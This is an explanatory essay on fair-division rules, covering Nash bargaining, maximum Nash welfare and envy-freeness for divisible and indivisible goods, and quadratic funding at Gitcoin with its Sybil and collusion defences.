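In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked what two people should agree on if either can walk away. Suppose Carlie and Dave can share 100 dollars if they agree on a split. If they don't, Carlie gets 40 dollars from another deal and Dave gets nothing. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, where each person's gain is measured from what they would get by walking away. If utility is proportional to money, each of them gains 30 dollars, so Carlie gets 70 and Dave gets 30.

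Nash showed that only this solution satisfies four axioms:

- No other possible agreement is better for one person without being worse for the other.
- If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Changing the units of one person's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- Removing agreements that they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change it either.

The proof starts with the agreement that has the largest product of gains, measured in units that make each person's gain from it equal to 1. If mixtures of agreements are also possible, no agreement can offer gains that add up to more than 2, because moving a little way towards it would raise the product above 1. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, the two people's positions would be interchangeable, so each would gain 1. The real situation offers only some of those pairs, but it includes the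 one where each person gains 1, so by the last axiom that agreement is still the solution.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the same agreement maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the gains. If the logarithmic rule were applied to the dollars each person ends up with instead of their gains, it would split the money 50–50. A designer who takes logarithms of total benefits in effect sets everyone's fallback at zero. That may well be fairer, since Carlie's extra 40 dollars reflect only her bargaining position.

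Kaneko and Nakamura extended the argument to groups of any size in 1979. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) lists Kaneko and Nakamura's axioms as Pareto optimality (the first axiom above), independence of irrelevant alternatives (the last), anonymity and continuity. A sum of square roots also satisfies Pareto optimality, anonymity and continuity, but the argument rules it out by starting from people's preferences, which have no common unit.

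### Divisible goods and a market with equal incomes

Suppose several people share goods that they can split, such as land or time in a building. Person i would get vᵢⱼ units of benefit from the whole of good j and receives a share xᵢⱼ of it. The Eisenberg-Gale program, from 1959, chooses the shares that

maximize Σᵢ log(Σⱼ vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ), where the shares of each good add up to at most 1

Computers can solve this program quickly, and *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends it to sequences of decisions. The original program's solution is also the outcome of a market in which everyone has one dollar of play money and prices are set so that everything sells when people buy whatever gives them the most benefit per dollar. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) credits this market to the economist Hal Varian and points out that it produces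 exactly the allocations that maximize Nash welfare. Nobody envies anyone else, because everyone could have afforded anyone else's bundle.

The equal incomes follow from maximizing the score. Giving person i more of good j raises the score at the rate vᵢⱼ/uᵢ. At the best division, everyone who holds some of the good must have the same rate, and nobody else can have a higher one. We call this shared rate the good's price. The total price of person i's shares is then the sum of vᵢⱼxᵢⱼ/uᵢ over all goods, which is uᵢ/uᵢ = 1 for every person.

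For other values of alpha, the same calculation gives person i an income of uᵢ^(1 − alpha). The square-root rule therefore works like a market in which people who benefit more have more to spend, whereas with alpha = 2 they have less to spend.

For example, suppose Carlie and Dave share a year's use of a flat and a boat. Carlie values the flat at 8 and the boat at 2, while Dave values them at 6 and 4. The logarithmic rule gives Carlie five sixths of the flat, and Dave the boat and the rest of the flat. The matching prices are 1.20 dollars for the flat and 0.80 for the boat, and each person spends one dollar. Carlie values her own share at 6.67 and Dave's at 3.33, while Dave values both shares at 5, so neither envies the other.

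Dave gets the whole boat under all five rules in the table, so only the split of the flat changes.

| Rule | Carlie's share of the flat | Benefits (Carlie, Dave) | Value of Carlie's share to Dave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 8.0, 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Square root | 95% | 7.6, 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Logarithm | 83% | 6.7, 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Alpha = 2 | 77% | 6.2, 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Max-min | 71% | 5.7, 5.7 | 4.3 |

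Dave envies Carlie under the linear and square-root rules, and he gets less than half of the 10 units that the flat and boat together are worth to him. The steeper rules avoid both problems here only because each person's values add up to 10. Eckart, Psomas and Verma prove in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (2024) that when everyone's values have the same total, any rule with alpha of at least 1 gives each of n people at least 1/n of that total. Every rule with a smaller alpha sometimes gives someone less. With three or more people, the steeper rules can still leave someone envious.

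When the totals are not equal, the steeper rules also lose this guarantee. In another example from the same paper, two people share ten identical items. One person values each item at 1, and the other values each at a billion. The linear rule gives all ten items to the second person, max-min gives nine to the first, and the logarithmic rule gives each person five.

However, a test for envy can't show who is better off, because it compares bundles using one person's own values. The even split leaves one person with 5 units and the other with 5 billion. If those numbers measured well-being on a common scale, a prioritarian would have good reason to prefer the max-min division. The absence of envy is more persuasive when nobody trusts comparisons of well-being between people.

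### Items that nobody can split

If two people both want a single painting, one of them will envy the other. The weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, requires only that removing some single item would end the envy.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that every allocation with maximum Nash welfare meets this standard and is also efficient, meaning that no other allocation helps someone without hurting anyone. It is efficient because helping someone without hurting anyone would raise Nash welfare. If there are too few items for everyone to benefit, their rule first gives something to as many people as possible, then maximizes Nash welfare among those people.

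Suppose the allocation with the largest product of benefits left Ben envying Ana even after any one item was removed from her bundle. We could then move one item from her to him, choosing the one with the smallest ratio of her loss to his gain. This item makes up no larger a fraction of her original bundle by her values than by his. Ben also values her original bundle more than his own bundle plus the item. The fraction of her benefit that Ana loses is therefore smaller than the item's share of Ben's new bundle, by his values, so the move raises the product of their benefits. This contradicts the assumption that the original allocation had the largest product, so removing some single item from Ana's bundle must end Ben's envy.

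Suppose Ben's own items are worth 3 to him, and Ana has three items, each worth 5 to her and 2 to him. If one item moves from Ana to Ben, her total falls from 15 to 10, a loss of one third. His total rises from 3 to 5, so the item makes up two fifths of what he now has. The product of their totals rises from 45 to 50.

Taking turns picking is enough to limit envy to one item, but it gives everyone nearly the same number of items, even when trading one item for several would benefit both sides. Caragiannis and colleagues found that maximizing the total or minimum benefit can leave more envy, and that maximizing either only among allocations that pass the one-item test can be inefficient. They also found that rounding the market's fractional shares to whole items doesn't always work.

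Spliddit, a free website for dividing things fairly, put the result to practical use. A user splitting an inheritance with three brothers tried the site's demo with three people and five equally valued items, and asked why the demo gave one person three items and the others one each. The logarithmic rule gives 2, 2 and 1, since 2 × 2 × 1 is more than 3 × 1 × 1. Spliddit switched to this rule in May 2016.

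The rule also guarantees each person a fraction of their maximin share, which is the most they could be sure of getting by dividing the items into one bundle per person and taking the one they value least. With two people, each always gets at least 62% of this share, and with three, at least half. In more than 95% of 1,281 real divisions from Spliddit, the rule would have given everyone their full share, and in none would anyone have got less than three quarters of it.

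### Why only the logarithm works

Suppose the tutoring service from earlier can offer only four whole sessions, each worth 4 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Only an even split ensures that neither would envy the other if one session were removed from the other's share.

| Rule | Sessions (Ana, Ben) | Who envies by more than one session |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4, 0 | Ben |
| Square root | 3, 1 | Ben |
| Logarithm | 2, 2 | Nobody |
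| Alpha = 2 | 1, 3 | Ana |
| Max-min | 1, 3 | Ana |

Under the square-root rule, the even split scores √8 + √2, or 4.24, and three sessions for Ana score √12 + 1, or 4.46, so Ana gets three. Ben gets one, and he would still envy Ana if she lost one of hers. The steeper rules fail in the opposite direction, because they give extra sessions to the person who benefits less from each.

Suksompong (2022), in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, proved that the logarithm is the only function whose sum always passes this test, even for two people. The proof depends on how much one more item adds to the sum. Going from one session to two doubles a person's benefit, which adds log 2 whether a session is worth 4 or 1. Under any other function, there is some number of sessions at which the amount added by one more depends on what a session is worth. Values can then be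 chosen so that maximizing the sum gives another session to someone who already has too many. Yuen and Suksompong (2023), in *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare*, extended the result to all rules that depend only on benefit levels, including those that aren't sums.

The other rules still fail under a looser standard, which allows envy as long as removing a fixed number of items, k, would end it. With 100 sessions, the square root gives Ana 80 and Ben 20, so Ana would have to lose 60 before Ben stopped envying her, and that number grows with the number of sessions. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) prove in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* that, for any fixed k, only the logarithmic rule always meets this standard. It is also the only rule that always passes a still weaker test, in which k extra items would be enough to bring each of n people up to 1/n of the value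 they place on all the items.

These theorems allow people to value the goods in any way, and other rules can provide the same guarantee when those values are more restricted. The following results come from Eckart and colleagues and from *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024).

| Restriction on values | Rules that keep envy within one item |
|---|---|
| Every item is worth 0 or 1 to each person | Every strictly concave sum |
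| Equal totals, two people | Alpha of 1 or more, but not the square root |
| Equal totals, three or more people | Only the logarithm |
| Whole numbers | The logarithm, the harmonic rule and possibly others |

The harmonic rule scores a benefit of x as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x, which behaves much like a logarithm but is finite at zero. It would have given the same guarantee as the logarithmic rule on Spliddit, where each person divides 1,000 whole points among the items.

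The harmonic and square-root rules can avoid an unattractive result of the logarithmic rule. In an example from Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, ten people share ten items. One allocation gives the first person a value of 10 and everyone else a value of 1. Another gives the second person nothing and everyone else at least 9. Both are efficient and keep envy within one item. The logarithmic rule picks the first allocation because any other leaves someone at zero. The harmonic and square-root rules pick the second, which has a total value of 83 instead of 19.

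### Finding the best allocation

When items are indivisible, even approximately maximizing Nash welfare is hard. Researchers measure an algorithm's success by the geometric mean of the benefits. Viswanathan (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP*, proves that if the unique games conjecture, a standard assumption about hard problems, is true, then guaranteeing more than about 93% of the best geometric mean is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Fan and colleagues use an earlier hardness result to show that finding the best policy for a learning agent can also be hard.

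The best fast algorithms guarantee about 69% of the maximum Nash social welfare. *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (2026) improves on the previous record by about 10^−80, according to its author's estimate, which *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) reports.

A division with a high geometric mean can still be unfair. In the tutoring example, giving Ana three sessions and Ben one reaches 87% of the best geometric mean but fails the one-item test. *Improving Nash Social Welfare Approximations* notes more generally that existing approximation algorithms lose some of the exact solution's guarantees.

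Small groups may not need an approximation. Caragiannis and colleagues' program found exact solutions for 50 people and 150 items in under 30 seconds, using Spliddit's point system. When everyone values the items identically, a simple method also works well. It hands out the items from most to least valuable, giving each to whoever has the least so far. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) reports that this method reaches at least 94% of the best geometric mean. The method also ensures that removing one item from an envied person's share eliminates the envy, because each person had no more than anyone else just before receiving their last item.

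### Other kinds of values, unequal claims and false reports

The one-item guarantee holds when a bundle is worth the sum of its items. If further items add less and less to what a person has, the logarithmic rule can break it. The rule still guarantees something weaker, that another person's bundle, minus one item, would add no more to yours than yours is already worth. If items are worth more together, like a bicycle frame and its wheels, in some cases no efficient allocation keeps envy within one item.

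The guarantee also treats everyone's claim as equal. For unequal claims, a designer can multiply the logarithm of each person's benefit by a weight. These weights correspond to unequal incomes in the market for divisible goods. According to *Easier, but Not Easy*, a 2025 result by Feng and Li lets fast algorithms reach about 69% of the best weighted geometric mean too.

The logarithmic rule is less reliably fair when claims are weighted. Suppose two heirs share 14 identical coins, and one has a claim to a tenth of the estate and the other to nine tenths. The weighted rule gives them 1 and 13 coins. The first heir then has 1 coin for each tenth claimed, while the second has 1.44, or 1.33 after losing a coin. This split fails a natural weighted version of the one-item test, while a split of 2 and 12 would pass. But the test may be the wrong standard, because exact shares would be 1.4 and 12.6,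 and the nearest whole-number split is 1 and 13.

People can also gain by misreporting their values. In the flat and boat example, suppose Dave claims to value the flat at 7.5 and the boat at 2.5. The boat's price falls from 0.80 to 0.50 dollars, which leaves him enough to buy a third of the flat instead of a sixth. His true benefit rises from 5 to 6, while Carlie's falls from 6.67 to 5.33. She still doesn't envy him, because the guarantee holds for anyone who reports truthfully, whatever others do.

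*Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, by Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, explains that truthfulness, fairness and efficiency generally conflict when values are additive. When every item is worth 0 or 1 to each person, however, the logarithmic rule with a fixed way of breaking ties achieves all three, and even a group of people can't gain by lying together. The square-root rule has the same guarantees if it breaks ties the same way, because all strictly concave sums choose the same allocations when values are 0 or 1.

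### Chores

None of this carries over directly to chores. Minimizing the product of people's burdens would give all the chores to one person, because everyone else's burden would be zero and so would the product. Minimizing the sum of squared burdens splits ten identical chores evenly between two flatmates who mind them equally, but if one of them minds every chore three times as much, the other gets nine of the ten.

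Eckart and colleagues prove that no rule based only on cost levels can avoid this kind of result. Even when chores are divisible, no such rule can guarantee that everyone's cost stays below n times their fair share, where n is the number of people. Every possible division already keeps costs within n times the fair share. It helps to divide each person's costs by what doing all the chores would cost them. For two people, minimizing the sum of the squares of these adjusted costs always keeps envy within one chore. For three or more, squares can fail to do this, as can any power lower than n.

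## What does the square root do in quadratic funding?

Quadratic funding divides a pool of money among projects according to the donations they attract. Its formula takes the square root of each donation, whereas the rules discussed so far apply the square root to what people receive. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed the method for things like open-source software, which people can use without paying.

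If donor i gives cᵢ dollars, the project receives

(Σ √cᵢ)²

A sponsor's fund pays a match equal to this amount minus the donations. One person who gives $9 gets no match, because the square of √9 is 9. If nine people give $1 each, their project gets $81, of which the fund pays $72. Multiplying out the square shows that the match is the sum of 2√(cᵢcⱼ) over all pairs of donors. The nine donors form 36 pairs, and each pair adds $2.

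The amount a project receives also equals the number of donors, times the sum they gave, times one minus the Atkinson inequality index of their gifts at alpha = 1/2. So for a given sum, a project gets more when more people give and when their gifts are more equal.

### Why selfish donors fund the best amount

Donations alone usually provide too little for a public good. Suppose each of 100 residents gets 2√F dollars of benefit from a park with a budget of F dollars. Their total benefit is 200√F dollars, so one more dollar in the budget adds about 100/√F dollars of benefit. The park is worth expanding until that added benefit falls to $1, at a budget of $10,000. But each resident gains only about 1/√F dollars from the extra dollar, so if residents consider only their own benefit, nobody has a reason to give more once the budget reaches $1.

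Under quadratic funding, a donor's dollar also raises the match. If donor i gives slightly more, the budget rises by (Σ√cⱼ)/√cᵢ for each extra dollar. Write Vᵢ′(F) for the benefit she gets from one more dollar in the budget. She keeps giving until her gain equals what she pays:

Vᵢ′(F) × (Σ √cⱼ) / √cᵢ = 1, which means that Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ / Σ √cⱼ

The right-hand side is her share of the sum of square roots, and the donors' shares add up to 1. Their marginal benefits therefore also add up to 1, so the last dollar in the budget brings one dollar of benefit in total. For the park, each resident gives $1, the fund adds $9,900, and the park gets its $10,000.

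The same equation shows why the formula needs a square root. A donor who benefits three times as much as her neighbour from the last dollar of funding contributes nine times as much. The root turns nine back into three, so each donor counts in proportion to her marginal benefit. It corrects for how people respond to the match and does not give priority to the worse off.

Quadratic funding aims to maximize the linear sum of benefits, measured in money. If a rich resident is willing to pay three times as much as a poor one for a park that does them both the same good, the rich resident's benefit counts three times as much. Buterin and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that society has already distributed resources fairly in some other way. They say that the generous treatment of small gifts follows from the logic of the mechanism rather than from any principle of equity they imposed.

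The proof also assumes that donors care only about their own benefit, that a project's value to them doesn't depend on what other projects get, and that they ignore what the match costs. If donors pay for the fund through taxes and take this into account when they give, spending on a project may stop when another dollar would still bring two dollars of benefit. Donors also have to guess what others will give, since their own best gift depends on it. A wrong guess can leave a project with too much or too little even if nobody cheats. The hardest assumption to meet in practice is that the fund can pay whatever match the formula requires.

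### A pool that runs out

Suppose project A has 100 donors who give $1 each, and project B has 10 donors who give $10 each. Both raise $100. The formula sets total funding at $10,000 for A and $1,000 for B, so the ideal matches are $9,900 and $900. If the fund has only $1,080, a tenth of what it needs, it can pay each project a tenth of its ideal match, which is $990 for A and $90 for B. A scheme that matched every donated dollar at the same rate would pay each project $540.

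Influence is fairly even across the donors. A $10 gift adds 3.16 to B's sum of square roots and a $1 gift adds 1 to A's, so giving ten times as much brings about three times the weight. But the formula then squares each project's sum, which concentrates the money on the project with the larger crowd. (A square root applied to the money each project received would instead favour an even split.)

On the theory's own assumptions, an 11 to 1 split still gives A too little, even though both projects raised the same amount. A limited pool does the most good when the last dollar brings the same total benefit in every project. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) shows that scaling down the matches generally doesn't achieve this, and gives a formula for the benefit of the last dollar. If the donors chose their gifts knowing that the fund would pay a tenth of the ideal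 match, A's last dollar brings $9.17 of benefit and B's brings $5.26. As the match shrinks, donors increasingly consider only their own benefit, and each donor to A then neglects 99 other people, compared with nine for B.

Large rounds can exhaust a pool because the ideal match grows with the square of the number of donors. Pasquini's study examines two rounds held in late 2020 by Gitcoin, a platform that mainly supports software for the Ethereum blockchain. In the three main categories, the ideal match was about 12 to 20 times the available pool in the first round. In the second, it was about 50 to 120 times the pool, after the number of donors grew from 1,234 to 4,953. About 80% of gifts in the first round were under $10, and people often spread small gifts over several projects, which raises the ideal match further. When sponsors increased the pool by a quarter partway through that round,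 the shortfall barely changed.

Within four days, the matching money in the main categories fell short. After that, projects competed for a fixed sum, so every extra dollar of match for one project came from the others.

### Who received the money at Gitcoin?

Gitcoin runs the largest quadratic funding program. Gitcoin's *Quadratic Funding* (2026) reports over $60 million in grants to more than 3,700 projects. Vitalik Buterin reviewed several of the early rounds.

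In his *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019), Buterin noted that popular projects got more match per dollar donated, as well as more in total. Prysm raised $3,848 and drew a match of $8,566, or $2.23 per dollar. Nimbus raised $1,129 and drew $496, or $0.44 per dollar. The theory can justify this gap if the project with more donors benefits a wider public, but Buterin found it hard to argue that one was a more public good than the other, since they are competing programs that do the same job for the Ethereum network. He blamed part of the gap on unequal attention, because marketing that attracts N people can bring in funding proportional to N².

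He suggested trying a gentler formula, which raises each gift to the power 2/3 and the sum to the power 3/2. In the example above, A would get $871 and B $209. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl had already considered formulas of this type and found that they systematically underfund projects that bring a small benefit to many people. A gentler exponent therefore weakens both the reward for publicity and the correction for free-riding that was the reason for using the formula.

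*Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*, Buterin's review of a 2020 funding round, shows how much the number of donors can affect the match. A fund for changing Ethereum's transaction fees had raised about $20,000 early on, mostly from a few wealthy donors, and stood to get a match of about $4,000. A social media campaign then brought in many small donors, and the match rose to $35,578. In a separate category for racial justice, one project took over 80% of the pool. Buterin guessed that this was because it had taken part in earlier rounds, while few donors knew the other projects.

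Some people who run rounds have similar doubts. For *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds on Gitcoin. Six complained that the original formula gave too much to the most popular projects, and some called it a "popularity contest". One of them added that popularity only helps for a while, because projects that don't deliver lose support in later rounds.

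None of this shows whether the money did more good than it would have under another method. Buterin judged the 2019 results by his own view of which projects deserved support. He liked most of the top recipients, but was disappointed that the fund for maintaining Gitcoin itself drew a match of only $202.

### Caps on a single project

Many rounds limit the share of the pool that one project can take, and pass the excess to projects below the limit. With a limit of 60%, project A would get $648 instead of $990, and B would get $432.

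The table covers five rounds from 2025. Mathildadv.eth's *GG23 Pre-Ratification Proposal* sets out the pools for the April rounds, and Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) lists the awards. The October figures come from Giveth (2025), a donation platform that ran those rounds with Gitcoin.

| Round | Pool | Cap per project | Most that five projects could take | Share the top five took |
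|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, developer tools | $200,000 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| April, infrastructure | $200,000 | 10% | 50% | 44% |
| April, applications | $200,000 | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| October, developer tools | $200,000 | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| October, interoperability and analytics | $100,000 | 15% | 75% | 53% |

In three of the five rounds, the top five projects received all or nearly all that the cap allowed, so these shares mostly reflect the organizers' choice of cap. In October's developer-tools round, ten of the 55 projects reached the cap and together received half the pool, so the Gini coefficient of the awards was at least 0.32. One of those ten had 604 donors and another had 29, but both received $10,000. These rounds also used a variant of the formula that tends to move money away from the top projects, so the original formula might have concentrated the money more.

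The theory does not determine what the cap should be. Giveth's *ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025) describes another round, with a pool of $80,000, in which the cap was 7%. If large crowds reflect large public benefits, a cap takes money from the projects where it would do the most good. A cap is easier to defend if some of those crowds result from publicity or fraud.

### Fake accounts

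A project gets no match if its only donor gives $100. If she splits the $100 among 100 accounts she controls, they count as 100 donors of $1 and the ideal match is $9,900. If she does this for her own project and it competes with A and B for the $1,080 pool, her project gets $517, A's match falls from $990 to $517, and B's falls from $90 to $47.

Researchers call this a Sybil attack. It works because the square roots of 100 small, equal gifts add up to ten times the square root of one gift of the same total. Any strictly concave function of contributions rewards splitting in the same way. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) studied the attack in votes at five blockchain organizations. If votes counted by the square root of each account's holdings, an attacker with many accounts could match the honest voters' power with about 1,200 to 4,000 times less money than under a linear rule. Other concave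 rules also depend on who counts as one person, though the incentive to cheat is unusually direct when the reward is cash.

Buterin and colleagues warn that without effective controls on fraud, the fund becomes a "money pump" for whoever exploits it first. Their main remedies are identity checks, audits of small groups that receive large matches, and heavy penalties.

Gitcoin has found patterns that look like such attacks. Its *Leveling the Field* describes 207 blockchain accounts, all created at around the same time, that gave similar amounts to one project and nothing to any other. Buterin also reported that the 2020 round had attempted bribery, people impersonating projects, and many donations with money that clearly came from a single source.

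### Donors who cooperate

Real people can get the same advantage by working together. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who each put $1,000 into a sham project and divide the proceeds. If the fund pays at a tenth of the full formula, the project receives $1 million, or $10,000 for each member. However, a member who secretly contributes nothing still gets $9,801 and keeps her $1,000, which leaves her $801 better off than if she had contributed. Unless the group can watch and punish its members, it is likely to fall apart.

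Pasquini notes that this protection is weaker when rounds repeat, because members can punish a defector in the next one. He considers 25 people who agree to split their gifts among each other's projects. With an unlimited fund, the deal is profitable if more than 20% of them keep to it. If the fund can pay only a twentieth of the ideal match, about 60% is enough. In the 2020 data, about 20% of project team members' gifts to other projects were reciprocated. That could reflect deals of this kind, but people in a small community might also like each other's work.

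Friendship alone can distort the result. Suppose one project benefits two people, and another benefits one person with eight friends who each value a benefit to her as much as one to themselves. If everyone, including the friends, donates $1, the formula prescribes matches of $2 for the first project and $72 for the second. If a fixed pool is divided in proportion to these amounts, the second project gets 97% of it, although it benefits fewer people. Miller and colleagues prove that the original formula provides more than the best amount of funding whenever donors care about one another in this way.

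Buterin and colleagues acknowledge a paradox in quadratic funding. They want it to help communities pay for what they share, but it relies on the members not already having strong ties to each other.

### Checking who the donors are

Identity checks are the most direct defence against fake accounts. In a 2024 round, Gitcoin used a statistical model that compared each account's transaction history with those of known human and known fake accounts. Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results* reports that the model classed 42.39% of participating accounts as very likely fake, and that Gitcoin excluded their donations from matching. Those accounts had given 22.55% of the donated money.

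These figures show that the check made a large difference to who counted, but judging how often it was right would require independent evidence about which accounts were fake. Gitcoin admits that the model sometimes mistakes honest new users for fakes. An alternative is to ask donors to collect proofs of identity from other services, but some may not bother for a gift of a few dollars.

Cheaper identity checks are easier to get around. In the 2020 round, the cheating that Buterin knew of came mostly from accounts verified through the programming site GitHub, not by text message. A year earlier, he had noted that people could probably buy convincing GitHub accounts for between tens of dollars and a hundred. At the time, a new donor's first dollar could sometimes draw a match of more than $100, while anything she gave above $100 drew almost nothing. He therefore recommended a limit of a few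 hundred dollars on the match that any one account can direct.

Identity checks can't stop real people from selling their donations. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* reports that projects did better in several rounds when they promised to give their donors free digital tokens. Gitcoin forbids such rewards and removed two projects from matching in April 2025 for offering them. Another platform, clr.fund, encrypts donations so that donors can't prove to a briber where their money went. This makes bribes riskier to offer, but it doesn't affect friends who trust each other.

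### Discounting pairs of donors

A second defence reduces the match for people who often support the same projects. In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin multiplies the match from each pair of donors by

M / (M + T)

Here T is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects both donors support, and M is an amount the organizer chooses. As T grows, each further increase adds less to the pair's match, which can't exceed 2M in total.

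Suppose M is $10. Two people who each put $10,000 into a sham project would draw $20,000 under the original formula, but just under $20 with the discount. A hundred fake accounts giving $1 each would still draw $9,000 instead of $9,900, because each pair of accounts has only a dollar in common. Lowering M wouldn't distinguish the fake accounts from project A's 100 honest donors, because their gifts look exactly the same. The discount works well against a few people with a lot of money, but identity checks are also needed to stop one person from using many accounts.

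Gitcoin used a version of this discount in the 2019 round, and Buterin compared the results with what the original formula would have paid. One project funded mainly by two gifts of $4,500 got $415 instead of about $2,000. Another, whose largest gift was $100, got $1,274 instead of $750. Buterin had also expected the discount to favour projects that attract different groups of donors, but he found no such effect. He thought this was because the Ethereum community was not yet divided enough.

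The discount also hurts donors who agree for good reasons. In a discussion of the proposal, one reader worried about donors who care strongly about climate change and support every project on it. Buterin accepted that the discount penalizes genuinely strong preferences, but argued that close-knit groups need less help because they have other ways to organize. His argument seems more convincing for a company's employees than for strangers who share a concern.

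### Matching across groups

Cluster matching goes further by basing the match on agreement between groups of donors. In the version that Miller and colleagues describe, the organizer first sorts donors into groups, which may overlap. For each pair of groups, the organizer adds up the gifts from people who belong only to the first and the gifts from people who belong only to the second, then takes the square root of the product of the two sums. A project therefore earns a match only if people on both sides of at least one pair support it.

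Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it treated the supporters of each project as a group. A person who gives to three projects belongs to three groups, and her weight in each depends on how she divided her money.

This stops the simplest attack completely. If 100 fake accounts give to one project and nothing else, they all belong to a single group and draw no match. The 207 suspicious accounts would have added nothing either. But the same is true of project A's 100 honest donors if A is the only project they support. (Gitcoin later changed the calculation to include indirect connections between donors and projects, so this result may not hold exactly in recent rounds.)

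An attacker can respond by having each fake account also make small gifts to other projects. In April 2025, a member of Gitcoin's forum alleged that some accounts were doing this with money from the projects they supported. Gitcoin asked for the evidence. It had already conceded in *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20* that no version of quadratic funding can fully prevent fake accounts if the organizer sees only the donations.

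The evidence in favour of cluster matching comes largely from the people who designed it. Miller and colleagues report that managers chose it, or a blend of it with the original formula, in 32 of 38 rounds after its introduction in late 2023. All eight managers they interviewed thought it distributed money better. In simulations with 25 donors in five groups, it produced at least as much total benefit as the original formula across the cases tested. But the simulations had one project, an unlimited fund and no fake accounts, so we can learn little from them about how well the method handles fraud or competition for a limited pool.

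Grant recipients often find the results hard to understand. After the April 2025 rounds, one recipient pointed out that a project with 41 donors and $80 in gifts received a match of $5,298, while another with 79 donors and $250 received $356. Gitcoin told others with similar questions that cluster matching favours projects whose donors come from different communities and also support other projects. One project that had brought in many people new to Gitcoin ranked fifth in its round by number of donors but about 22nd by match. Its team asked Gitcoin to publish simple measures of donor diversity so they could explain the result to their supporters.

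Half of the managers interviewed worried that the method gives projects less reason to recruit donors. Another objection was that people lose influence when they independently reach the same conclusion about which projects deserve support. Because the calculation uses the projects as groups, it treats these people the same way as friends or one person with several accounts.

Gitcoin no longer relies on quadratic funding alone. In 2025, it moved some established projects to a separate track that paid them for measured past results, and kept quadratic funding for discovering newer ones.

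## What must be measured before a concave rule can be used?

Donations are easy to measure because a dollar is the same size whoever gives it, and giving nothing is an obvious zero. Benefit levels have no such common unit or natural zero. If a music service scores one user's week at 6 and another's at 3, the first user may be twice as well served, or just better served, or the two scores may not be comparable at all. Concave rules differ in which of these comparisons they require.

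### What each rule compares

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of outcomes into an overall ranking meets four conditions that look mild. Amartya Sen responded in 1970 by letting the method use more than rankings, including comparisons between people. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) sets out a test that comes from Sen's work. Some changes to the numbers keep all the meaningful information, as switching from metres to feet does for lengths. If such a change alters which outcome ranks higher, the rule depends on something nobody has measured.

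Suppose we can compare gains and losses between people, but not levels. We may know that Ana gains more from a change than Ben loses, without knowing which of them is better off. Adding 50 to all of Ana's numbers then loses no information. The linear rule passes the test, because every total rises by 50 and the ranking of options stays the same. It is the only rule that passes while also treating people alike and meeting Arrow's other conditions. If we can compare levels but not gains, similar conditions plus a weak requirement of fairness lead to max-min.

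A concave sum requires a meaningful zero as well as comparable levels and gains. Suppose a rule ranks (8, 14) equal to (10, 10). Without a meaningful zero, we can shrink or stretch everyone's numbers around 10 without losing information, so (9, 12) and (6, 18) must also be as good as (10, 10). The generalized Gini rule with weights of 2 and 1 meets this condition, since it scores all four outcomes at 30. A concave sum with an alpha of about 2.5 also ranks (8, 14) equal to (10, 10), but it ranks (9, 12) above them and (6, 18) below. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, proves that when levels and gains are comparable but there is no meaningful zero, any continuous rule that respects unanimous gains must be a weighted sum, though the weights may vary, as they do with rank in the Gini rule.

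The alpha family needs a zero as well, because its weights depend on how many times better off one person is than another.

| Rule | What must be comparable between people | A change that never alters the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Gains and losses | Adding a different constant to each person's numbers |
| Max-min | Levels | Any increasing relabelling, the same for everyone |
| Generalized Gini | Levels, gains and losses | Adding the same constant to everyone's numbers |
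| Square root, alpha = 2 and so on | Levels, gains and losses, with a shared zero | Multiplying everyone's numbers by the same factor |
| Logarithm | Nothing, but each person needs a zero | Multiplying each person's numbers by a different factor |

It is not obvious how to construct a welfare scale with a zero. Length has a zero because we can lay rods end to end and compare the results, and Nebel, in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, studies what would follow if welfare could be measured in a similar way. Roberts describes a more practical substitute, which is the income that would leave a person as well off in some standard situation as they actually are. This is an amount of money, so it has a unit and a zero. But using it to compare people relies on the conjecture that two people with the same amount are equally well off.

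### Units

Suppose a scheduling assistant helps Ana and Ben equally, but records her benefit in hours saved and his in minutes. His numbers are then k = 60 times too large compared with hers. For any k,

√(k × u) = √k × √u

log(k × u) = log k + log u

Under the square root, Ben's term counts √60 (about 7.7) times as much. Under the logarithm, his term only gains a constant, which can't affect the choice.

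The error grows when the system divides a budget. If the assistant has 100 hours of computing time to share and both users start from zero, the square-root rule gives Ben more than 98 hours because he appears to be 60 times as productive. The logarithmic rule gives each user 50. At alpha = 2, the mistake reduces Ben's share instead, and Ana gets about 89.

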